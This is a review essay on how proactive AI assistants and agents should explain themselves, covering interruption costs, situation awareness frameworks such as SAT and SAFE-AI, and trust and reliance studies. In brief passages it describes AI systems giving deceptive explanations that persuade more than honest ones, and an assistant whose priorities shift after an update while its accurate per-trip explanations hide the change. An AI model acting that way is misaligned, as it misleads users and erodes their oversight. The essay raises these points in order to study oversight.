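Two recent experiments tested assistants that offer programmers help without being asked. In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025) had 18 programmers each complete three small Python projects, using a different version of an assistant for each. One version mostly waited for requests. The second also stepped in at moments such as when the programmer ran the code or finished a block of it. The third did the same but showed what it was doing, with its own cursor and a bubble indicating its intention. It also let people hold separate conversations about different parts of the code.

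After each project, the programmers rated their experience on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Version | Felt disruptive | Aware of what the AI was doing |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for requests | 1.56 | 6.56 |
| Steps in unasked | 4.61 | 4.17 |
| Steps in unasked and shows its activity | 3.78 | 5.44 |

Participants found both versions of the assistant that stepped in significantly more disruptive than the one that waited. Pu and colleagues write that showing the assistant's activity reduced disruption, but the difference between the two versions that stepped in was not statistically significant (p = 0.131). With only 18 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit.

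The programmers took less time to understand each response when the assistant stepped in (about 19 seconds, compared with 34.5), but they did not finish the projects significantly faster.

The researchers also tracked 398 unrequested interventions. Programmers used 53% of them and ignored or didn't notice 35%. The other 12% were disruptions, in which the programmer stopped to look, found the help useless, and dismissed or reversed it. People were most receptive after changing several lines at once or running their program, when there was something new to discuss. They disliked help triggered by inactivity, since they were often thinking. Lumière had treated a pause as a sign that someone might want help, but it can also mean that they don't want to be interrupted.

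In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran a larger experiment with 65 students. Each student spent 20 minutes programming with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of three versions that also made suggestions. Two versions waited at least 20 seconds between suggestions, and one of them could also preview changes in the student's code. The third, the persistent version, waited only 5 seconds and offered up to five suggestions at a time, while the other two offered up to three.

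| Version | Increase in tests the code passed | Students who preferred it to the ordinary assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 18% | 90% |
| Suggestions with previews | 12.1% | 80% |
| Persistent suggestions | 11.6% | 47% |

The persistent version improved the students' code about as much as the version with previews, but fewer than half the students preferred it to the ordinary assistant, and some called it distracting or annoying. This is the best evidence here for the first part of the warning from Zhang's group, because people can experience help as an interruption even when it improves their work.

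However, the ordinary assistant couldn't see the students' code, while the others could, so some of the improvement may have come from better information rather than from offering help unasked. Chen and colleagues had also removed some of the instructions that guided the persistent version's suggestions, so frequency may not be the only reason people disliked it.

The evidence for the rest of the warning is weaker. In the experiment by Pu and colleagues, people felt significantly less aware of what the AI was doing when it stepped in without showing its activity than when it waited for requests. Some also felt they understood their own code less well. Both findings suggest a loss of situation awareness, but both are self-reported. There is little sign that people lost trust. Half of the programmers came to rely on the assistant to write code while they reviewed it, and several worried about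 relying on it too much. Langfred's concern about high trust fits these findings better than it fits the claim Zhang's group cited it for.

### When an explanation is a second interruption

An explanation takes time to read, so it lengthens the interruption. Horvitz's rule can show when this is worthwhile. Suppose again that unwanted help costs 4 and wanted help gains 6, but that half of the people who need the help undo it because they think it is a mistake. The average gain is then 3. Suppose also that any explanation would prevent this, but that a one-line reason costs 1 to read and a full account costs 4, whether or not the person wants the help:

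| What the assistant provides | Cost if unwanted | Gain if wanted | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help without a reason | 4 | 3 | 0.57 |
| Help with a one-line reason | 5 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Help with a full account | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |

The one-line reason lowers the threshold for offering help, so the assistant can offer it in more situations. The full account raises the threshold because reading it cancels most of the benefit of the help. For someone who would have accepted the help anyway, even the one-line reason is a burden and raises the threshold from 0.4 to 0.5.

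These numbers are invented, and neither programming experiment compared the same help with and without a reason. The cursor and the bubble in the experiment by Pu and colleagues are close to an explanation, since they showed what the assistant was doing and where. These signs were meant to make the interruption easier to follow. Eight programmers said the signs made them more aware of the assistant's actions, but four found them distracting.

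All three versions in the experiment by Chen and colleagues introduced each suggestion with a single sentence, such as a short description of a bug fix. Students could open the suggestion to see the code and a brief explanation, or ignore it. This is a sensible way to limit how much students have to read, but it didn't make up for the persistent version making suggestions too often.

An assistant can also make an interruption less disruptive by waiting. The person going to the meeting doesn't have to leave until 9:05, so at 8:50 the travel assistant has time to let them finish their slide. Its message should include the reason. If it says it wants to cancel the taxi and mentions the bridge two minutes later, it interrupts the person twice, and they may use those two minutes to try to save the booking. Spreading an explanation over a task can make it easier to follow, but each part should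 arrive when the person has to attend to the task anyway.

Langley requires agents to explain themselves *on request*, which largely avoids the problem because the person decides when to ask. Zhang's group makes a stronger demand that applies even before anyone asks, so it can't always avoid the problem.

### Agents that act instead of giving tips

The Office Assistant mostly wasted people's attention. An agent that acts for its user, like the travel assistant, can also waste their money or send an email they didn't want sent.

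An agent that buys something in the background may not interrupt its user, but Horvitz's rule covers all the harm of unwanted help, including the trouble of returning a purchase or apologising for an email. If a mistaken purchase does 54 units of harm and a welcome one does 6 units of good, the agent should be more than 90% sure that the user wants something before buying it unasked. Asking first would interrupt the user, but it would usually be much less trouble than the mistake. When an agent acts silently, unlike when it offers a tip, the user may also not know that there is anything to ask about.

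*Less Interaction But More Explanation* (Jang and Sundar, 2026) argues that people who use such agents need less routine conversation with them but more communication for oversight. It proposes three kinds of explanation. Action-process explanations cover what the agent did, in what order and why. Uncertainty explanations cover what it assumed and where it is most likely to be wrong. In systems with several agents, coordination explanations cover how the agents divided the work and settled disagreements. Without coordination explanations, users may treat agreement between agents as independent confirmation, even if all the agents relied on the same source.

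Jang and Sundar recognise that too much explanation can defeat its purpose. They criticise the agent mode in OpenAI's ChatGPT for displaying more steps than people can review, which may make them less willing to check anything. They also want agents to discuss their plans with users before starting, especially when mistakes would be serious. Users are already thinking about the task at that point, so the discussion is less likely to interrupt anything else.

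Jang and Sundar's main solution is to let users choose which explanations they see and when, much as Lumière's slider gave people control over suggestions. The proposal is plausible, but they didn't test it with agents. In the supporting experiment they describe, people felt more in control when they could adjust the tone and length of an AI system's answers. That is a much simpler choice than deciding in advance which of an agent's actions they will want to know about.

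Designers therefore still have to choose good defaults, and the harm a mistake could do is a better guide than the number of steps. The travel assistant should ask before it cancels the taxi, because the person may not be able to get another one at ten to nine. The fares and forecasts it compared can stay in its records until somebody asks for them.

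## Explanations and situation awareness

A person can ask why the assistant cancelled the taxi only if they know that it did. Keeping the details in a record until somebody asks therefore works only for people who notice that there is something to ask about. Mica Endsley, who studies how people work with machines, treats noticing as the lowest of three levels of situation awareness:

- *Perception* is noticing the relevant facts.
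- *Comprehension* is understanding what those facts mean.
- *Projection* is foreseeing what will happen in the near future.

At 8:50, the person with the meeting could be missing something at any of these levels:

| Level | What the person needs to know | What may happen if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The bridge has closed, and the assistant has cancelled the taxi | They wait outside for a taxi that isn't coming |
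| Comprehension | The taxi would have used that bridge, and the detour takes 75 minutes | They think the assistant overreacted and rebook the taxi |
| Projection | They will arrive at 9:50 if they leave at 9:05 | They work on their slides until 9:20 and arrive late |

The higher levels depend on the lower ones. Someone who hasn't heard that the bridge is closed can't work out what the closure means for the taxi, though hearing about it doesn't guarantee that they will. People work out what facts mean by using a mental model, their own idea of how something works. A person who knows the city's roads can work out from the closure alone that the taxi will be late.

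### Pausing the task to ask questions

Endsley also developed the most widely used test of situation awareness, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Researchers run a simulation of the task, freeze it at random moments and ask the person questions about what is going on. They compare the answers with the true state of the simulation. To choose the questions, they list the person's goals, the decisions each goal involves, and the information each decision requires.

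Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, propose evaluating explanations with this kind of test. In their example, an engineer monitors a rover on another planet. The researchers might ask the engineer how full the battery is (perception), how much power the rover needs to reach its next stop (comprehension), and whether it can get there and still do its scientific work (projection). The traveller could be asked whether the bridge is open, when the taxi would have arrived, and what the assistant will do if the train is late.

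Questions that test situation awareness have right answers, which matters because people judge their own awareness poorly. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) cites Endsley's analysis of 37 studies, which found a very weak correlation between how aware people were and how aware they thought they were. But a test that hides the task also tests memory, so it may count against a traveller who has forgotten the arrival time but knows where to look it up.

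### How automation erodes awareness

People tend to lose situation awareness when they watch a machine do a job instead of doing it themselves. Endsley attributes this to poor displays, lapses in vigilance and a loss of mental engagement. When the machine fails, the person is "out of the loop" and struggles to take over. One study she cites found 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had great difficulty understanding what the automation was doing and working with it correctly.

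Improving the automation can make this problem worse. Endsley's automation conundrum is that the more a system does, and the more reliably it does it, the less likely the people overseeing it are to know what they need to know when they have to step in. Someone who plans their own journeys knows where the station is and which bridge the taxi takes. After a year of leaving the planning to the assistant, they may know neither, and will have to find out when the assistant stops working.

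People may not realise this is happening to them. In a study of Tesla drivers that Endsley describes, 46% believed that Autopilot improved their situation awareness, yet 45% reported more complacency and 21% relying on it too much. She suggests that awareness varies more with an autopilot, because drivers have more opportunity to look around but at other times their minds wander.

An explanation can replace some of the information that people lose when they stop doing a task, but it can't ensure that they pay attention. Another approach is to leave part of the work to them. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored intermediate ways of dividing a task between a person and a computer. For example, the travel assistant could find two routes and let the person choose, which would keep them informed but be less convenient.

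### Two frameworks for what an agent should tell people

In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) turned Endsley's levels of situation awareness into a list of what an agent should reveal about itself. They developed this model, known as SAT, at the US Army Research Laboratory. Sanneman and Shah later based their SAFE-AI framework on the same levels and meant it to cover both agents and learned models that make predictions.

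| Level | Chen and colleagues | Sanneman and Shah | From the travel assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions | What the system did, is doing or has decided, and the inputs it used | "I cancelled the taxi and bought a train ticket." |
| 2 | Its reasoning, and the constraints it considered | Why it did this, and what that means for its goals | "The bridge has closed, so the taxi would arrive at 10:20." |
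| 3 | Predicted results, the chance of success, and how uncertain these are | What it will do next, what it would do in other circumstances, and what would change the result | "You should arrive at 9:50. With the bridge open, I would have kept the taxi." |

The main difference between the two frameworks is that Chen and colleagues start from what the agent could disclose, while Sanneman and Shah start from the decisions a person has to make, so two people who work with the same agent may need different information. In the rover example, the engineer needs to know about the battery, and a scientist on the same mission needs to know how the rover classifies rocks. Sanneman and Shah suggest starting with SAT, selecting what each person needs, and adding whatever is missing.

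Chen and colleagues also allow an agent to skip a level. When time is short, they write, an operator may need only the proposed action and its expected result. "I've booked a train that gets you there at 9:50" could be enough for someone running out of the door, but not for someone who still believes the bridge is open.

The levels cover most of the questions a traveller might ask. "What did you do?" belongs to level 1, "Why?" and "Why not the taxi?" belong to level 2, and "What will you do next?" belongs to level 3. Neither framework has a level for "Was that right?", which calls for a justification.

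The frameworks also don't test whether an explanation matches the agent's actual reasons. If an assistant gave someone a false arrival time, researchers could discover this by pausing the task and asking questions. They could detect an invented reason this way only if they knew the real one.

Sanneman and Shah acknowledge that knowing about the agent is only part of knowing about the situation. The traveller also has to know whether the station has a lift, which the assistant may never have considered. Endsley separates awareness of the task, awareness of the agent, and awareness of how the person and the agent are dividing the work. Both frameworks deal mainly with awareness of the agent.

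The levels also don't determine how much to tell people at once. Sanneman and Shah treat this as a separate question of workload, which depends on how long each message is and how many messages people receive over time. Chen and colleagues expected more information to increase the operator's workload, unless the agent took over some of the operator's calculations, such as estimating a plan's chance of success.

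### Displays that reveal more about the agent

An experiment with a simulated robot that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers tested SAT one level at a time. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), which reviews research based on the model, describes the design. Participants watched a virtual environment for threats while keeping track of the robot on a screen. Each of them used four versions of the display, in varying order:

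- The basic version showed the robot's location, goal and resources, and what it perceived around it.
- Another version added the main reason for its current action, such as saving time.
- A fuller version also added predictions, such as when it would arrive and what resources it would use.
- The fullest version also showed how uncertain the robot was about its information.

When the researchers asked SAGAT-style questions, participants understood the robot's reasons better with the predictions than with the reasons alone. They also foresaw its future state better with the predictions than with either of the simpler displays. Both effects were moderate (η², the share of variation in their answers that the display accounts for, was just over 0.06). The four displays did not differ in reported workload, and adding the uncertainty did not help further.

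This is good evidence that information from an agent can improve people's awareness of that agent. It is weaker evidence that giving reasons helps, because the review reports no gain in comprehension from adding the reason alone. People may have understood the reason better once they saw where the plan was leading. The questions were about the robot, so the answers don't show whether people became better or worse at spotting threats.

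Other experiments measured performance. Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) studied operators of several unmanned vehicles who worked with an agent that recommended plans. According to the 2018 review, the operators performed better and trusted the agent more as it became more transparent, and their workload did not rise. Helldin and colleagues (2014) studied participants who classified targets with the help of an automatic classifier. Information about its sensors' accuracy and uncertainty helped them classify more targets correctly, but they took longer to decide and reported more workload. The effect on workload may have differed because a predicted result is easier to use than a measure of sensor accuracy.

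Better performance doesn't prove better awareness, though. If a display predicts that one plan will succeed and another will fail, an operator can pick the right plan without understanding either. Endsley cites broader evidence from two large meta-analyses, which found that transparent automation improves people's situation awareness and reduces out-of-the-loop problems.

### Explanations that helped novices and hindered experts

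In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021) found that the same explanations can help some people and hinder others. Participants played the building game Minecraft with an agent that gathered and made materials for them. According to the summary in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026), novices did better when the agent reported what it was doing, but not when they saw its full decision tree, a branching diagram of how it chooses its actions. Experts did worse with explanations, presumably because reading them disrupted how they already worked with the agent. Participants rated the agent more highly when it explained itself, whether or not this helped them play.

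Paleja and colleagues sorted people into novices and experts by how well they performed, so "expert" means someone good at this game. The result still makes sense in terms of situation awareness. A person who already knows what the agent is about to do gains nothing from a message about it, but has to look away from the game to read it.

The agent in Minecraft followed rules that people had written. Fernandes and Sardinha wanted to know whether explanations would help with an agent that had learned its behaviour, so they used *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks make onion soup together. Their agent has two parts. A "manager" picks one of twelve subtasks, such as putting an onion in a pot, and a "worker" carries it out. Both learned by reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for good results. The explanations put the manager's choice into words ("Now I'll…"). Unlike the rationales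 invented for the *Frogger* agent, they report the choice that directs the agent's movements.

In a pilot with eight students, a message at every step overwhelmed the players. The final version produced messages only at useful moments, such as when the human was in the agent's way or the agent changed subtask, and never more than one every six seconds. The researchers then had 38 people play four games of 80 seconds each:

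| | No explanations (14 people) | Text (14) | Speech (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 125.0 | 112.9 | 116.0 |
| Improvement per game | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Bond with the agent, from 1 to 7 | 4.65 | 4.26 | 3.23 |

Only the difference in bond was statistically significant. Workload was similar in all three groups. The participants rated their familiarity with video games at 8.1 out of 10 on average, so they may have needed little help.

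Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt to an agent faster, because the groups that received them improved more from game to game. But those groups may have improved faster only because the messages held them back at the start. A straight line through the average results rises from about 118 to 132 points without explanations, and from about 100 to 128 with them. The researchers didn't pause the game to ask questions, so it's unclear whether people who received explanations had learned more about the agent.

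### What the players found missing

Some players in the text group didn't notice the messages until the later games. One said they had been watching the middle of the screen, while the messages appeared at the bottom. Nobody missed the spoken messages, but the agent could announce one subtask and then switch to another, because the manager chooses again at every step. One player noticed this in the last two games and began to watch what the agent did instead of reading its announcements.

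An explanation can be faithful and still mislead people about what comes next. "I'm going to get a plate" accurately reported the agent's current choice, but people heard it as a commitment, as they would from a human cook. The agent had no plan beyond that step. People can rely on the travel assistant's "I'm taking you by train" for longer, because the assistant has a plan and watches for events that would change it.

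Fernandes and Sardinha think these broken commitments explain why people who heard the agent speak felt less of a bond with it. That is plausible, but this group had only ten people, who heard a synthetic voice whose quality varied between browsers. An unpleasant voice could have had a similar effect.

Players also wanted the agent to respond to them. One complained that they couldn't tell it to act differently or agree with it on who would do what. Another would have preferred "Get out the way" to "I'm trying to serve a plate". The agent couldn't base that kind of message on what the player was trying to do, because it treats the player's position as part of the kitchen's layout and has no model of their intentions.

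Better predictions may help people more than better descriptions of the present. Fernandes and Sardinha cite a study by Wang, Chen and Liu (2024), who trained a separate program to predict an *Overcooked* agent's next moves and showed these predictions to the human player. This improved coordination, even though the program did not explain why the agent made those moves. As with the squad robot, the result suggests that people who act alongside an agent benefit most from knowing what it will do next.

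### Awareness as a condition for using an explanation

In *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, Endsley holds that when tasks change quickly, displays of the present and the near future support situation awareness best, while explainable AI mostly explains what has already happened and helps people build mental models. Pilots and drivers have little time to study the reasons for each action as it happens. If they study them beforehand or afterwards, they are better prepared to interpret what they see the next time.

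The two kinds of information overlap more than this division suggests. "The bridge has closed" explains the cancelled taxi and also gives the person information about the city that they need right now. A comparison of the fares explains the choice of ticket but can wait until the evening.

People also need some situation awareness already to make use of an explanation that is supposed to improve it. "The bridge has closed" means little to a visitor who doesn't know that there is a river between the hotel and the meeting. In the rover example, Sanneman and Shah point out that a very skilled engineer could use an explanation of the rover's present behaviour to work out what it will do later. Most people couldn't do the calculations in time and would need to be told the prediction. The novices who gained nothing from the decision tree may have had the same difficulty.

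A wrong mental model is harder to deal with than a missing one. Endsley cites Druce and colleagues (2021), who found that people readily form very inaccurate ideas of how AI systems work, and that these ideas are very hard to correct. A traveller convinced that the assistant always picks the cheapest ticket may take the news about the bridge as an excuse. In *Towards an Explanation Space to Align Humans and Explainable-AI Teamwork*, Cabour, Morales-Forero and colleagues (2021) therefore want designers to study what users already know and how they work before deciding what a system should explain.

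If the best-informed operators also read the most explanations, the explanations may have informed them, or they may have already known enough to find the explanations useful. The squad-robot experiment avoids this problem because every participant used every display, but its averages could hide that some people gained a lot and others gained nothing. A better test would first measure awareness, then give explanations to a random half of the participants and check who benefits. The comparison of novices and experts in Minecraft comes closest to this.

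Langley's requirement that agents explain themselves on request doesn't help people who wrongly feel well informed, because they have no reason to ask. They need the agent to volunteer the basic facts, such as that the taxi has been cancelled.

Zhang's group warned that help that people don't recognise damages their situation awareness. These experiments support the narrower claim that messages can take up attention and are least worthwhile for people who already know what the agent is doing. The group's rover and escape-room studies don't support the warning either, because they didn't test awareness directly.

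### The agent's awareness of the person

The squad robot's display included what the robot believed its human teammates were doing. The 2018 review calls this a first step towards transparency in both directions, and proposes controls that would let people correct the robot, for example by changing the priority of its constraints. If the travel assistant displayed "walking to the station: 10 minutes", a person on crutches would see that it had overestimated their walking speed.

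Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, argue that agents built on language models make this two-way awareness essential. Such agents are open-ended in ways that earlier systems weren't. They choose and revise their own sequences of actions, and they produce fluent text whose accuracy is hard to judge. Their behaviour can also change between uses because of updates, new tools or stored memories, so a person who understood the agent last week may misunderstand it today.

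Lou and colleagues apply Endsley's levels to the agent as well as the person:

- At the level of perception, the agent has to pick up the person's instructions, preferences and habits.
- At the level of comprehension, it has to represent what the person is trying to achieve.
- At the level of projection, it has to anticipate how the task will develop and how the person will respond.

They also want researchers to measure what they call projection congruence, meaning how far the person and the agent expect the same future and give the same weight to competing goals. Researchers could extend the pause-and-ask test to measure this, for example by stopping the journey at 8:55 and asking both the traveller and the assistant when the traveller will arrive, what could go wrong, and whether being late would be worse than climbing three flights of stairs. Both might predict arrival at 9:50 but answer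 the last question differently, which would show that they weigh the goals differently. Researchers would also need to check the agent's answers against its behaviour, because a language model can produce a fluent forecast that doesn't affect what it does.

Lou and colleagues' proposal is an argument and a research agenda that they haven't tested in an experiment, but the *Overcooked* players asked for much the same thing. The agent they played with wasn't built on a language model, so the need for an agent to understand its partner extends beyond the language-model agents that Lou and colleagues discuss.

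They also claim that shared awareness can coexist with a loss of oversight. Suppose an update makes the assistant give more weight to price. The person and the assistant might agree every morning about the route, the arrival time and the next step, while the person never learns that the assistant has stopped considering faster but more expensive trains. The assistant could explain each journey accurately without revealing the change. To keep control, the person would also need to be told when the assistant's priorities change and be able to change them back.

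## Explanations and trust

If an update makes the assistant favour cheap tickets and nobody tells the person using it, that person will probably trust it as much as before, even though it now serves them less well. A good explanation ought to help them notice the change and adjust their trust. In many experiments, though, explanations have mainly made people more willing to accept whatever a system recommends.

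### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as an attitude: a person's expectation that an agent will help them achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, such as taking the train the assistant has booked. Trustworthiness is a property of the agent, namely how well and dependably it does its job.

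People who distrust an assistant may still take the train it suggests because they have no time to find another way, while people who trust it may book their own taxi because that is less effort than typing a request. Researchers therefore can't predict what people will do from a trust questionnaire, or infer how much they trust the agent from their behaviour alone. For example, Zakershahrak and colleagues counted how many of a rover's actions people questioned, but people may question an action for several reasons.

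People can trust a system too much or too little. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation malfunctioned. The crew didn't intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

Trust can also be right on average but wrong in particular cases. A person might trust the assistant equally with their daily commute, which it nearly always gets right, and with a trip with three changes in a foreign city, which it often gets wrong. Lee and See call this poor resolution. They also want trust to be specific, so that someone can trust the assistant's arrival times without trusting it to check for lifts.

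Lee and See point out that designers may have to trade performance against how easily users can trust a system to the right degree, because the methods that perform best can be very hard to understand. For example, an assistant that compares only three routes may miss a faster fourth, but its user can more easily tell when it has gone wrong. Lee and See think the simpler system could sometimes be the better choice.

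### Why more trust is the wrong aim

Lee and See advise designers to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." In *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering*, Melo (2026) sets the same goal for AI agents that work with programmers. Melo says programmers should accept useful suggestions, question uncertain ones and override those that conflict with the project.

In the 2004 study that Zhang's group cited in its warning about lost trust, Claus Langfred found that high trust was a problem in self-managing student teams whose members also had a lot of individual autonomy. People who trust each other check each other's work less, and when they also work separately, mistakes can go unnoticed. According to *Too much of a good thing*, an account from his university, WashU, he concluded that all teams need at least some monitoring.

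The study doesn't show that trust in software has the same effect. But an assistant that books and cancels on its own has a lot of autonomy, and a user who trusts it completely has little reason to check what it did.

Appropriate reliance means accepting an agent's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Suppose an agent makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. Whenever the person rejects one, they decide for themselves and are right 60% of the time:

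| What the person accepts | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct after rejecting | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of all outputs | 56 | 14 | 18 of 30 | 74 |
| 90% of all outputs | 72 | 18 | 6 of 10 | 78 |
| 90% of right and 40% of wrong outputs | 72 | 8 | 12 of 20 | 84 |
| Everything | 80 | 20 | None rejected | 80 |

Only the person who accepts right outputs more often than wrong ones does better than the agent alone. If a is the share of right outputs they accept and b the share of wrong ones, the number of correct decisions is

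80a + 0.6 × [80(1 − a) + 20(1 − b)] = 60 + 32a − 12b

When a and b are equal, the formula becomes 60 + 20a, so more acceptance always helps, but the total never exceeds 80. Because the agent is better at the task than the people it advises, an explanation that made them accept all its advice more readily would improve their decisions without making them better at spotting its mistakes. If the agent were also right only 60% of the time, the formula would be 60 + 24a − 24b, and accepting all its advice more readily would not improve their decisions. Testing whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad is therefore easiest with an agent that is about as accurate as they are.

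### More acceptance of right and wrong advice

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed this problem in earlier research. In one study they cite, people who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with help from an AI system. But the system alone was right 87% of the time, so people would have done better by always agreeing with it.

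Bansal and colleagues ran their own experiments with 1,626 participants, choosing tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI gave its answer and its confidence. Some participants also received explanations, which were highlighted words in the reviews or short written arguments for the logic questions.

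On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. Highlighting the words behind the answer as well gave 88%, which wasn't significantly different. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, which the overall averages don't show.

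The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, highlights improved accuracy by 5% compared with showing only its confidence. Most people could spot these mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that seeing obvious errors taught them to rely on the AI less.

The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often, but their decisions were no more accurate overall. Doubting a recommendation helps only if the person can find a better answer.

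These experiments used a text classifier that predates modern chatbots. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a similar test with answers from ChatGPT. They gave 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation, with links to sources, with both or with neither:

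| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had picked questions most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. Sources therefore moved people toward appropriate reliance, though their effect was modest. Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a link.

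The explanations were justifications in the sense used here, because Kim and colleagues had told ChatGPT which answer to defend. Its arguments for wrong answers were about as convincing as its arguments for right ones. When there were no sources, participants rated the justification at 5.52 on a seven-point scale for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

Contradictions in explanations helped people notice mistakes. One explanation included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also listed populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People agreed with a wrong answer 70% of the time when its explanation contained a contradiction, compared with 83% when it didn't. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained one, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

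Kim and colleagues collected ChatGPT's answers in the summer of 2024, and newer models make fewer factual mistakes, which changes the average effect of explanations. If 90% of the answers had been right and people had behaved the same way, explanations would have raised their accuracy from about 63% to 72%. But people would still have caught fewer of the remaining mistakes with explanations than without them. A newer model may also contradict itself less, which would remove a useful warning.

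The older pattern seems to hold for language models in general. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reviews research on reliance and reports that explanations can increase it, while expressions of uncertainty can reduce it. There is less evidence about agents that plan and act, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) still lists the effect of explanation quality on trust as an open question.

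Explanations don't always increase trust. In Winikoff's study of a pancake robot and a rescue drone, full explanations reduced trust compared with no explanation. Winikoff also cites a study by Kaptein and colleagues in which participants were less likely to follow a system's recommendation when the system explained itself, perhaps because they already knew what the explanations contained. If the recommendations are good, rejecting them is as much a failure as accepting bad ones.

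### Explanations without content

People sometimes respond to the presence of a reason more than to its content. In a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz, someone asked to go ahead of others at a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed without being given a reason, 94% agreed when told the person was in a rush, and 93% agreed when given the empty reason "because I have to make copies". When the person had twenty pages, the empty reason worked no better than giving none. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) summarises the researchers' interpretation that people consider a reason carefully only when something prompts them to.

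Malin Eiband and colleagues tested such "placebic" explanations in a 2019 laboratory study of a program that recommends food. Among the 30 participants, empty explanations produced levels of trust similar to those from real ones. An empty explanation from the travel assistant would be "I cancelled the taxi because another option was more suitable". A study this small could easily have missed a difference, but it suggests that a high trust rating is poor evidence of a good explanation.

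A false explanation can be worse than none. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that explanations from deceptive systems convinced people more than those from honest ones and could strengthen people's belief in misinformation.

Giving people longer reasoning doesn't necessarily protect them from trusting it when it is flawed. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers put errors into the step-by-step reasoning that accompanied a language model's judgements. Participants' trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's conclusion, and those who agreed more and trusted more found fewer errors. If a step was missing, people could assume it was too obvious to mention. Agreeing may have made participants less likely to look for errors, or finding no errors may have given them more reason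 to agree.

### When people check the answer

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people often accept wrong advice because checking it isn't worth the effort. An explanation can reduce this overreliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

They tested this in five studies with 731 participants in total. People had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the exit the AI recommended. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

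In small and medium mazes, people accepted wrong answers about equally often with and without the path marked by a coloured line. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, the marked path reduced over-reliance, because following a line is much quicker than solving a maze of that size. Written directions such as "left, up, right" contained the same information but didn't help, since people had to trace each step themselves.

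People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. This fits the photocopier experiment, in which an empty reason stopped working once the favour became larger.

The idea can be written as a simple inequality. If p is the probability that the agent is wrong, L is the loss from an undetected mistake and c is the cost of checking, a check that catches every mistake is worthwhile when

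c < pL

Suppose a mistake would waste 30 minutes of a person's time. If one recommendation in five is wrong, it is worth spending up to six minutes checking each one. If only one in a hundred is wrong, it is worth spending up to 18 seconds. As agents become more reliable, explanations therefore have to make checking quicker, or people will sensibly stop checking. When mistakes are more serious, longer checks are worthwhile.

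In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. The result shows that people reject advice they can see is wrong, but it is hard to reproduce outside the laboratory because the researchers knew where the errors were, and an agent that could find its own errors this easily would usually correct them. A designer could instead have a separate program check the agent's claims, for example by comparing its train times with the official timetable.

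A maze solution is also easy to check, because a person can follow the path to the end and see whether it crosses a wall. The travel assistant's claim that the bridge has closed is nearly as easy to check on a traffic map. Its forecast that the detour will take 75 minutes is much harder to check, and an explanation that adds more forecasts may give the person more to read without giving them anything they can check.

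### Whether justifications persuade and explanations inform

Justifications may seem to persuade people while explanations inform them, since a justification argues that a decision was good. Rosenfeld and Richardson lend this idea some support, as they expect justifications to argue that a decision is correct, for instance through persuasive argumentation. In *Exploring Effectiveness of Explanations for Appropriate Trust*, Verhagen, Mehrotra and colleagues (2022) draw a related distinction between purposes. They argue that an explanation meant to convince someone to live more healthily should look different from one meant to improve a firefighter's awareness of a dangerous situation.

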